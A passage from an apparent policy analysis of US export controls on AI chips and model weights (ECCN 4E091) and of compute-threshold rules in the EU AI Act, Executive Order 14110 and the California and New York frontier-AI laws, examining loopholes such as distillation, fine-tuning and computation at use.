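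Exporters still need a licence, but under the rule BIS decides case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so these limits also look designed around particular products. In this case BIS says so, and gives the H200 and MI325X as examples.

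The definition of memory speed covers memory on and off the chip's package, but not memory that the chip reaches over its link to other devices, as long as the exporter includes that traffic in the link speed. The exporter has to report the link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it. A designer could therefore move some memory to the other side of the link to keep the memory speed below 6,500.

A new design of that kind would run into other conditions, though. BIS's summary confines the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must also provide several certifications with its application, including these:

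- Exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from chips for them.
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have received since it went on sale.
- The chips are not for military use, and no prohibited party will have remote access to them.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its customers, and the exporter has described its physical security.
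- Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment.

Limiting exports to China to half of American sales removes the reason for making a chip like the A800, because a chip designed only for China has no American sales and so none could be exported. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could have up to 500,000. The limit is expressed in units in the rule's introduction, but in combined total processing performance (TPP) in the regulation itself. This makes no difference for a single model, but it could if one application covered several.

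These conditions control quantity and use as well as speed, so they cover some things that a limit on each chip can't. They are also much harder to check. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP, but it can't determine who will log in to the chip from another city, or whether a factory in Taiwan would otherwise have made something for an American customer. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems too low.

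The new policy also depends on China wanting the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). But the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

One certification covers model weights trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that the buyer will not transfer those weights to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Counting the H200s in a building would not reveal such a transfer, because weights are a file that somebody can copy without removing anything from the building.

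## How did the United States define the model weights it controlled?

BIS tried to control model weights directly a year before it wrote the H200 conditions. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came out in the last week of the Biden administration and added ECCN 4E091 to the control list. This would have been the first export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

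BIS singled out the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Outsiders can often read about a model's design or work it out, but the model produces nonsense until somebody trains it, which takes thousands of advanced chips and several months for the largest models. Someone who has the weights can also remove safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Because weights are easy to copy, a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's abilities.

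The entry's heading covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The entry controls an artefact, the parameters, and uses a threshold of training operations as a proxy for capability. Most of the drafting went into defining "parameters" and "operations" and into the exclusions.

### Parameters

A parameter is "any value learned during training", which covers both a model's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and its biases, the numbers it adds. The entry sets no minimum quantity, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by splitting the file, as Dukhovni proposed to do with the chaffing software. Half the file still consists of parameters. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original file unchanged and put the new numbers in a small add-on file. Those numbers are also learned values, so the entry would cover an add-on for a controlled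 model.

The entry classifies weights as technology, although BIS describes AI models in the same document as "software programs". This classification brought weights under the deemed-export rule, which covers technology but not object code. BIS avoided much of this effect by exempting permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian laboratory could work with the weights, but a visiting Chinese researcher might have needed a licence to see them.

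### Operations

The technical notes show how to count operations, using a single layer with N weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

operations = 6 × N × D

The formula is also a good approximation for a language model, where each piece of data is a token. A model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. This would take nearly five months on 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed.

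Unlike TPP, the count doesn't depend on bit length, so a developer can't lower it by using numbers with fewer bits in training. It also includes "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and finishing the training later.

Computing used to collect and curate training data didn't count. This exclusion might have caused trouble with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the good ones more likely. Generating the answers can take more computing than training on them. The notes counted "all steps" in later training, but a developer could have said that generating answers was just data collection.

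A separate note on generated data would usually settle that argument, and it also covers distillation. It applies if more than 10% of the operations involve training on unpublished data that a single model generated. The developer must then add the operations used to generate the data. If the generating model's weights are unpublished, the developer must also add the operations used to train it. Checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned versions of a model count as the same model, and the developer does not have to count any operation twice.

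The wording is less clear when a model has several teachers. The 10% test refers to a single model, so a dozen unrelated teachers that each supply 8% of the training might not trigger it. But a later sentence covers data from "multiple models" that makes up more than 10%, which suggests that their shares should be added together. That sentence requires the developer to count only the teacher with the most training.

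An official who obtains a file of weights can count them, but can't tell from the file how much data the developer used or which model generated that data. Two files of the same size and format can therefore fall on opposite sides of 4E091's limit. Officials have to rely on the developer's records to apply 4E091, whereas a laboratory can test a chip's speed without asking the manufacturer.

### Why BIS counted operations

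BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It cited research showing that performance depends on the number of parameters and the amounts of data and compute, and that more compute is associated with better performance for a given design. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before training. This would help them comply, although BIS did not say so, because they could find out whether a model needed a licence before spending anything on it. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available.

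BIS chose 10^26 operations as much because of what it could still control as because of danger. It thought that some models below the limit had "concerning capabilities", but controlling them would have been ineffective because people had already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. The limit was therefore roughly where existing models ended, and it relied on government experts' forecast that the next models, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

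### Published models and the floating limit

The entry excludes published weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. As a result, a developer who needed a licence to send weights to a hospital in Brazil could have posted the same weights on a public website without one.

The entry also has an exclusion for closed models that are no better than what anyone can download. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal such a model. To apply the exclusion, an exporter has to find the most advanced published model, as judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and then work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. Call this number M. A closed model trained with fewer than M operations is free, so in effect

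limit = 10^26 or M, whichever is higher

When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so M was presumably below 10^26 and had no effect yet. M would have raised the limit as developers published larger models. BIS also specified that M should not fall when somebody finds a more efficient method, so that an exporter wouldn't lose the exclusion because of new research.

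In its introduction to the rule, BIS described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The entry itself converts the published model's capability into a number of operations and compares that number with the operations used to train the closed model, not with the closed model's capability. A developer that used computing power inefficiently could therefore need a licence for a model worse than the published one, while an efficient developer could export a better model without a licence.

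The second case was likely to be common. M rests on the assumption that closed-model developers use only published methods, but BIS wrote that "proprietary algorithmic advances" let them get more capability from the same amount of computing.

The limit also doesn't account for a capable published model that took little compute to train. Suppose a company publishes a model as good as the best closed ones, along with a method for training it with 10^25 operations. Nobody would then have much reason to steal the closed models, but the limit wouldn't move because M would still be below 10^26.

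Few exporters could have calculated M with confidence. BIS let them rely on its own guidance or on any technical opinions published by the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Exporters could also ask BIS to classify a model. In Kaplow's terms, the exclusion is a standard that officials planned to turn into a rule by announcing the answer.

### Closed models built on published ones

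Many companies download a published model, fine-tune it and keep the result to themselves. Their new weights are unpublished, but the entry excludes them if the additional training stays within an allowance:

allowance = 2.5 × 10^25 or M ÷ 4, whichever is higher

BIS's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the binding entry gives 2.5 × 10^25. The entry's figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. The 10% in the note on generated data is a separate test and doesn't limit fine-tuning.

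The minimum allowance matters only if the published model took at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because with a smaller model the total stays below 10^26. The allowance applies to training since the last published version, so a company that had used most of it could publish its current weights and start again with a full allowance, though everyone else would then have those weights too.

### Weights trained outside the United States

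A foreign direct product rule extends American export law to things made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS wrote one for weights that treats a data centre as the factory and its chips and servers as "major components". If those components are subject to the EAR and appear in certain entries, including 3A090, any weights they produce that meet 4E091 are also subject to the EAR.

Suppose a French company trains a model in France with 3 × 10^26 operations, on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The chips are subject to American law because their makers used American technology, and the weights are subject to it because the French company used the chips. As BIS pointed out, this doesn't necessarily mean the company needs a licence. France is one of the 18 partners, and a licence exception would have let the company send the weights to a Japanese firm, for example. To send them to an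 Indian firm, it would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default.

The rule was stricter for developers elsewhere. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in Brazil would have needed an American licence to move its own weights to its own data centre in Chile, and its application would again have faced a presumption of refusal.

BIS also said that foreign weights stay within the entry after fine-tuning or compression, even on equipment that the rule doesn't cover. The rule doesn't specify how much of the original training must happen on covered chips, so a developer who used a few Nvidia chips among many Chinese ones could not have been sure whether the entry covered the resulting weights.

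A company could avoid the rule by training on chips made without American technology, but BIS thinks few such chips exist. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports BIS's May 2025 warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR. On that view, the rule might also have covered weights trained on Ascend chips.

A foreign company could also train a model inside the United States, through an American subsidiary that rented chips from a cloud provider. Giving the subsidiary the finished weights there would not normally count as an export. BIS therefore added guidance that treated a customer whose parent company was outside the United States and the 18 partners as a warning sign. The provider should then ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

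### Five models

Suppose the best published model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and nobody could match it using published methods with fewer operations. Then M is 1.5 × 10^26, and the allowance for fine-tuning is 3.75 × 10^25. The table applies the entry to five invented closed models.

| Model | Operations that count | Within 4E091? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A large model trained from scratch | 2 × 10^26 | yes | its training history |
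| B. Model A, compressed | 2 × 10^26 | yes | its training history |
| C. The best published model, fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 operations | 1.8 × 10^26 in total | no | its published ancestor |
| D. A small model trained with 10^24 operations, 60% of them on answers from model A | more than 2 × 10^26 | yes | its teacher's training history |
| E. A model trained from scratch, slightly less capable than the best published one | 1.4 × 10^26 | no | the published model's capability, then its own history |

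Model A needs a licence because of how much computing was used to train it. It is probably very capable, but it would need a licence even if its developer had wasted the computing or trained it only to forecast the weather. BIS also described a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help amateurs make weapons, but training a specialised model of that kind may take far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case this threshold would not cover it.

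Model B is a copy of model A with each weight rounded from 16 bits to 4, which makes the file a quarter of the size. BIS evidently considered such weights still controlled, since the note to its foreign direct product rule lists this kind of compression among the changes that leave weights within the entry. An exporter could still argue that a rounded number is not a value "learned during training". Careful rounding usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, so a test based on capability would cover model B, as would one based on training history. If the developer rounded so crudely that the model stopped working, only the training-history test would cover it, because its training still took 2 × 10^26 operations.

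Model C needs no licence, even if it is better than model A at something dangerous. Its developer might have spent all 3 × 10^25 additional operations teaching it to break into computers. A model with the same abilities, trained from scratch with the same total of 1.8 × 10^26 operations, would need a licence. The distinction has some justification, because anyone with enough chips can download the same base model and train it further. But they may not have the developer's data, and 3 × 10^25 operations is a lot of computing, almost a third of the original limit.

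The drafters had thought about distillation, since the note on generated data covers student models such as Model D. But the note applies however little the student learned. Model D would still need a licence because of its teacher even if it were useful only for translating menus and did that worse than the best published model.

Under the note, a student model can be controlled even when its teacher is not. If model D had learned from model E instead, and generating the answers had taken 2 × 10^25 operations, D's total would be 1.61 × 10^26. The entry would then cover D but not E, although E is larger and more capable.

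A developer who wanted to avoid the note could train model D mostly on public text and spend the last 8% of the operations on model A's answers. None of model A's training would then count, and the total would be back to 10^24. Fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen set of examples can change a model a great deal, so the last 8% could give model D many of model A's abilities. Publishing the answers would also keep model A's training out of the total, because the note applies only to unpublished data. This is the AI rule's closest parallel to chaffing, since the developer uses a permitted process to get much of what the rule is meant to restrict.

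The developer of a student model may also be unable to calculate the total number of training operations. Someone who buys access to a closed model and trains a student on its answers doesn't usually know how many operations were used to train the closed model, and companies often keep that number secret.

The result for model E comes closest to depending on capability, because the exclusion exists only if a published model is good enough. But nobody tests model E itself. If its developer had worked less efficiently and used 1.6 × 10^26 operations to get the same model, the model would need a licence.

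### Withdrawn before anyone had to comply

The entry took effect in January 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the whole rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also told his enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

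The new administration complained that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. These complaints have little to do with how entry 4E091 defined weights. The rule also required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for most countries, and it would have caused the same complaints even if the entry had been drafted perfectly.

The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule on remote access to chips, effective 19 November 2026, removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. The new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

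The gaps in 4E091 were therefore never tested. Nvidia responded to limits on chips with the A800 and H20, but there is no comparable record of how developers responded to limits on weights. They might have stopped training just below 10^26 operations, kept a teacher model's answers to 8%, or moved their training to other chips. They might also have found it easier to apply for a licence.

The EAR still covers some weights despite the entry's removal. Unpublished weights are presumably still technology in the ordinary sense, so the catch-all controls can apply to them, and BIS can send a developer an is-informed letter about a particular customer.

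## Can training compute stand in for what a model can do?

President Biden had used the limit of 10^26 operations more than a year before BIS put it into 4E091. His October 2023 order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, such as the next word), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

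Most of these conditions describe how the developer made the model and how large it is. The condition about dangerous tasks is a broad function rule, since it covered abilities the model didn't have yet. It applied even to models with safeguards against misuse, which fine-tuning can often remove. The order didn't define "easily". Retraining that costs $5 million is easy for a government but unaffordable for most criminals. A developer also can't try every possible modification before deciding whether its model meets the condition.

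The Commerce Secretary was supposed to set technical conditions for which models developers had to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The lower threshold covered specialised biological models that 4E091 would probably have missed, but there was no equivalent for models that specialise in hacking.

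Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 10^26. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so the interim limit may never have covered a publicly known model.

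### The limits now in law

The European Union's AI Act sets a limit ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The limit applies to "cumulative" computation. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that help courts interpret it) includes the long first stage of training (pre-training), later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

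The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes another company's model as the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the second company can use up to 10^25 on fine-tuning without taking on a provider's duties.

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation.

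New York came close to covering distillation. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, that counted a model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. A model distilled from one of those also counted if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

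New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment making those changes in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definitions, in a bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), match California's almost word for word and contain no distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed that clause and the $100 million test.

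The deleted clause had its own gaps. It covered only "supervised" techniques that use a larger model to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so a student model as large as its teacher would have been exempt. The teacher also had to meet the 10^26 limit itself, so a model distilled from the student would have been exempt too. The clause would still have covered the simplest case, in which a company distils its largest model into a cheaper one and sells only the cheaper one.

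| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California, and New York as amended | New York's earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit (operations) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26, and $100 million of computing |
| Does fine-tuning count? | unclear | yes | yes | unclear |
| Does generating synthetic data count? | unclear | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Does a teacher's training count? | no | apparently not | no | no, but a separate clause covers some students |
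| Does computation at use count? | no | no | no | no |

The state laws also have a gap when two companies each do part of the training. A "frontier developer" must have trained a frontier model and must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The result took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. On the most natural reading, it has no frontier developer, because neither company used enough computation by itself. In Europe, company B would also not be covered, because it added less than a third of the original model's computation, but company A would already be well over the European limit.

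Legislators probably wanted to spare companies that only build on other people's models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or license such models are not frontier developers in New York. Company B does more than use, host or license them.

### Estimating a training run

Outsiders usually estimate training compute (C) with the formula from 4E091's technical notes, C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

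C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This training run is about the size of the one for the larger model in Meta's first Llama 3 release, and its compute is just under two-thirds of the European limit of 10^25 operations. A developer could train the same design on nearly 24 trillion tokens before reaching that limit. The 405-billion-parameter Llama that Meta released a few months later took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European limit but below the American ones.

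For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the European limit. The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

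Developers of closed models often publish neither N nor D. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developer-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. A regulator can use electricity use or cloud bills to spot a training run that a company has hidden altogether, but neither would reliably distinguish 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26.

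### Falling costs and a rising frontier

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. About five weeks later, the computation needed would fall below the European limit of 10^25 as well.

The number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability could plausibly fall threefold a year. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen about fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which reduce the price of each operation but not the number of operations.

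Ansari estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, so a limit that only the largest run exceeds today could cover many models in two years. One study he cites recommends raising the European limit to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

Whether a legislator should raise or lower the limit depends on what the limit is for. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, the limit should rise with them, as the MTOPS limits on computers did. If the aim is to watch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the limit should fall, because such a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. (Society may get better at defending itself, but not necessarily at the same speed.) A fixed limit gradually fails at both aims, because it covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier and misses more and more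 models with the ability it once represented.

The European and Californian laws mostly target frontier models. The AI Act measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the limit. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 so that they apply to models "at the frontier", but the Legislature must adopt any change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's definition of "catastrophic risk", however, describes fixed harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in an incident in which a model gave expert-level help with a weapon. A model could become able to give such help while falling further behind the frontier.

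### Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer get more capability from the compute that the law counts: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding models, and using a lot of compute when the model is run. They proposed a legal remedy for each.

Executive Order 14110 left a gap for fine-tuning, because a developer could stop training just below the compute limit, continue under another name and argue that the second stage didn't count. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. The laws now in force count fine-tuning even if the starting model is below the threshold.

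Pistillo and Villalobos thought it would be impractical to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and the website Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, whether in one round or several. They took this figure from experiments in which a model's average prediction error fell slowly as training compute rose. A drop of 2% in the error was the smallest that they could confidently distinguish from chance, and it needed

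(1 ÷ 0.98)^(1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much computation, or 14.4% more. This is a reasonable test for whether a model has become better in general. It is a poor test for whether it has become better at one dangerous thing, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved results on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

Other drafters have chosen different thresholds. The minimum allowance in 4E091 was a quarter of the main limit, SB 1047 used 3 × 10^25 operations, and the European guidelines use a third of the original model's computation. These rules had somewhat different purposes, but the spread suggests nobody has good evidence for any particular fraction.

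Reuse means training a new model with the help of an old one. Besides distillation, it includes kickstarting, in which the student can surpass its teacher, and "reincarnation", in which a developer reuses earlier work to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reuse can cut the computation to about a tenth, a saving near the top of the range. Some of their evidence concerns how much smaller the student is, not how much less computing it needs. In one set of experiments they plot, distillation saved 60%.

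They suggested two remedies for reuse. A law could cover any student whose teacher was above the limit, even if the developer never released the teacher. Like 4E091's note on generated data, this would also cover students that learned very little from their teachers. Alternatively, a law could divide the limit by ten for models built through reuse, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. That would be simple, but many developers use some material written by other models, so the lower limit might apply to nearly everyone.

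The state laws deal with part of the hidden-teacher problem. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it sells the model, and a large frontier developer must assess the risks of using the model internally. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies when the company deploys a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Deploying a student trained with 10^25 operations probably wouldn't trigger that duty, because the student isn't a frontier model and, having its own weights, probably isn't a modified version of its teacher.

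Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues the training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76%. If each stage is below the limit but the total is above it, the total probably counts under the wording "cumulative" in Europe and "other material modifications" in California. If the total is also below the limit, only a lower limit would cover the model. For expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a limit of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious, and a tenth of those figures in Europe.

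These discounts apply only to the techniques they name. A developer who saves 50% of the compute through model expansion would face a lower limit, but one who saves as much through better data or a cleverer design would not. To treat them alike, a drafter would have to keep adding techniques to the list. The list would also be a mechanism rule inside a proxy threshold, so a developer could avoid it as Rivest avoided "encryption", by getting the same result with a method the law doesn't name.

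### Heavy computation at use

Compute used to run a model is harder to address with a training limit, because it can improve the model's results after training ends. A user can let the model reason at length before it answers, or have it make a thousand attempts and keep the best.

The formula for training compute can be used to estimate how much computation a model normally takes to run. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is used most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^24 operations is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so this one would need roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Pistillo and Villalobos give about 10^11 as the normal level for such a model.

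They estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. General abilities usually stop improving after that, but mathematics and programming continue to improve, and running the model with 100,000 to a million times as much computation can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in the computation used to run a model is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about a fivefold increase. By that rule, 10,000 times the normal computation would make a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. The two estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote.

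Running a model more times makes up for less training compute best when answers are easy to check. A thousand attempts at a mathematical proof are much more useful if a program can pick out a correct one. Flaws in software are probably fairly easy to check too, since an attempted break-in either works or fails.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought that the higher cost of each answer might discourage developers from relying on this technique. That is more reassuring about products with millions of users than about someone who needs only a few good answers, and Ord expected the problem to appear first in "a small number of important tasks".

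Pistillo and Villalobos proposed converting the extra computation at use into an equivalent amount of training computation and adding it to the total. If a developer trained a model with 10^24 operations and then had it use 1,000 times the normal computation when run, a regulator would count it as a 10^26 model. But the developer doesn't always decide how much computation a model uses. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them for as long as their budget allows, so whether the same file exceeds the limit would depend on who is running it.

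Ord saw this as the basic difficulty. Training limits are meant "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a limit that counts computation at use would depend on how someone uses the model. He suggested a lower training limit, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from heavy computation at use. The rule would then depend again on something the developer controls. The lower limit would cover many more models now than when Ord wrote in early 2025, because developers now routinely train models to reason at length. He acknowledged that it would make the rule more complicated and leave "fewer bright lines".

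New York's earlier text would instead have required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could misuse a frontier model, modify it, or run it "with increased computational resources" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This would have avoided the conversion problem, because developers would have tested the model under heavy use instead of estimating how much training compute that use was equivalent to. But the requirement would have covered only models that were already frontier models, so it wouldn't have helped with the 10^24 model. The amended list of topics that a developer's safety framework must cover doesn't include this testing.

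*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared the European limit, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory approach, and found that none bases a duty on the computing used to run a model. The limits in California and New York, which the paper did not include, also count only training and modification. Once a model is above the limit, some duties do apply to its use. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents, and large developers must assess the risks of internal use. None of these duties apply to a model trained with 10^24 operations, however much computing someone uses to run it.

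### The case for a first filter

Supporters of compute limits can accept most of this. A limit is meant to pick out the few models a regulator should examine, and the examination can then assess what those models can do. Compute has an advantage over tests of ability here because, as BIS noted, developers budget for it before training. The AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that they will pass it, which may be long before there is a finished model to test.

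The limit also makes it easy for most people to see that the law doesn't apply to them. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, and found that fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25. A university laboratory can tell which side of the limit it is on without legal advice. California's annual review favours definitions of this sort, since officials must consider whether developers can determine their status early and simply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can determine their compute early and simply, but outsiders can't easily verify it.

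A first filter can catch too many models without much harm if the next step is only an examination. A developer whose large model turns out to be harmless has lost some time and money, and in Europe it can try to rebut the presumption. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, as it is in export licensing. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the limit because of its capabilities. In California and New York, no model below 10^26 operations is a frontier model, whatever it can do. The argument for a first filter is therefore good for the European limit, which is lower and backed by the designation power, and weaker for the American ones.

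### Regulating the company instead

Another approach is to regulate companies by size or spending. Distilling a model, expanding it or moving computation from training to use doesn't change how much a company earns, so none of these techniques would take a company outside the rule. The regulator could also look at everything the company does, including models it never sells.

The California and New York laws both reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliates counts, so a company can't avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report their assessments. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic information about their models, report critical safety incidents and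 avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

But a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, which means it must have passed 10^26 operations. The revenue test therefore closes none of the gaps in the compute limit, and it narrows the law further by exempting smaller companies from duties they would otherwise have. A company with $10 billion in revenue that stays below 10^26 operations, by distillation or any other means, has no duties under either law.

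Revenue is also an odd measure of what an AI developer can do. New York's earlier text applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors, spent half of it on training and had nothing to sell yet would have been a large developer under the earlier text. Under the amended text, it is an ordinary frontier developer and doesn't have to publish a framework, even if its model is the most capable in the world.

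Spending tracks ability more closely than revenue does, but like compute it becomes a less accurate measure over time, because a given ability costs less each year. A spending test would also miss a small team that gets good results cheaply from a published model. California's legislators recognised this problem in the findings at the start of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

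## What do exemptions for published weights leave uncovered?

A developer can avoid most export restrictions on a model, however much computing went into it, by publishing its weights. ECCN 4E091 excluded published weights, and the EAR's general exclusion for published technology and software will outlast that entry. The general exclusion applies only if recipients are free to pass the material on, so it would not cover weights under a licence that forbids sharing. It would clearly cover the weights of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released under the MIT licence, because that licence lets anyone copy, change or sell them.

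### Why export law exempts published material

One reason is free speech, since American courts make the government justify any attempt to stop people from publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* found that the outcome of encryption cases generally depended on whether the court saw the item as expressive or functional.

Another reason for these exemptions is that researchers can check and extend each other's work only if they can read it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018) therefore has a separate exclusion for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Similarly, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should classify such research if it wants to keep it secret.

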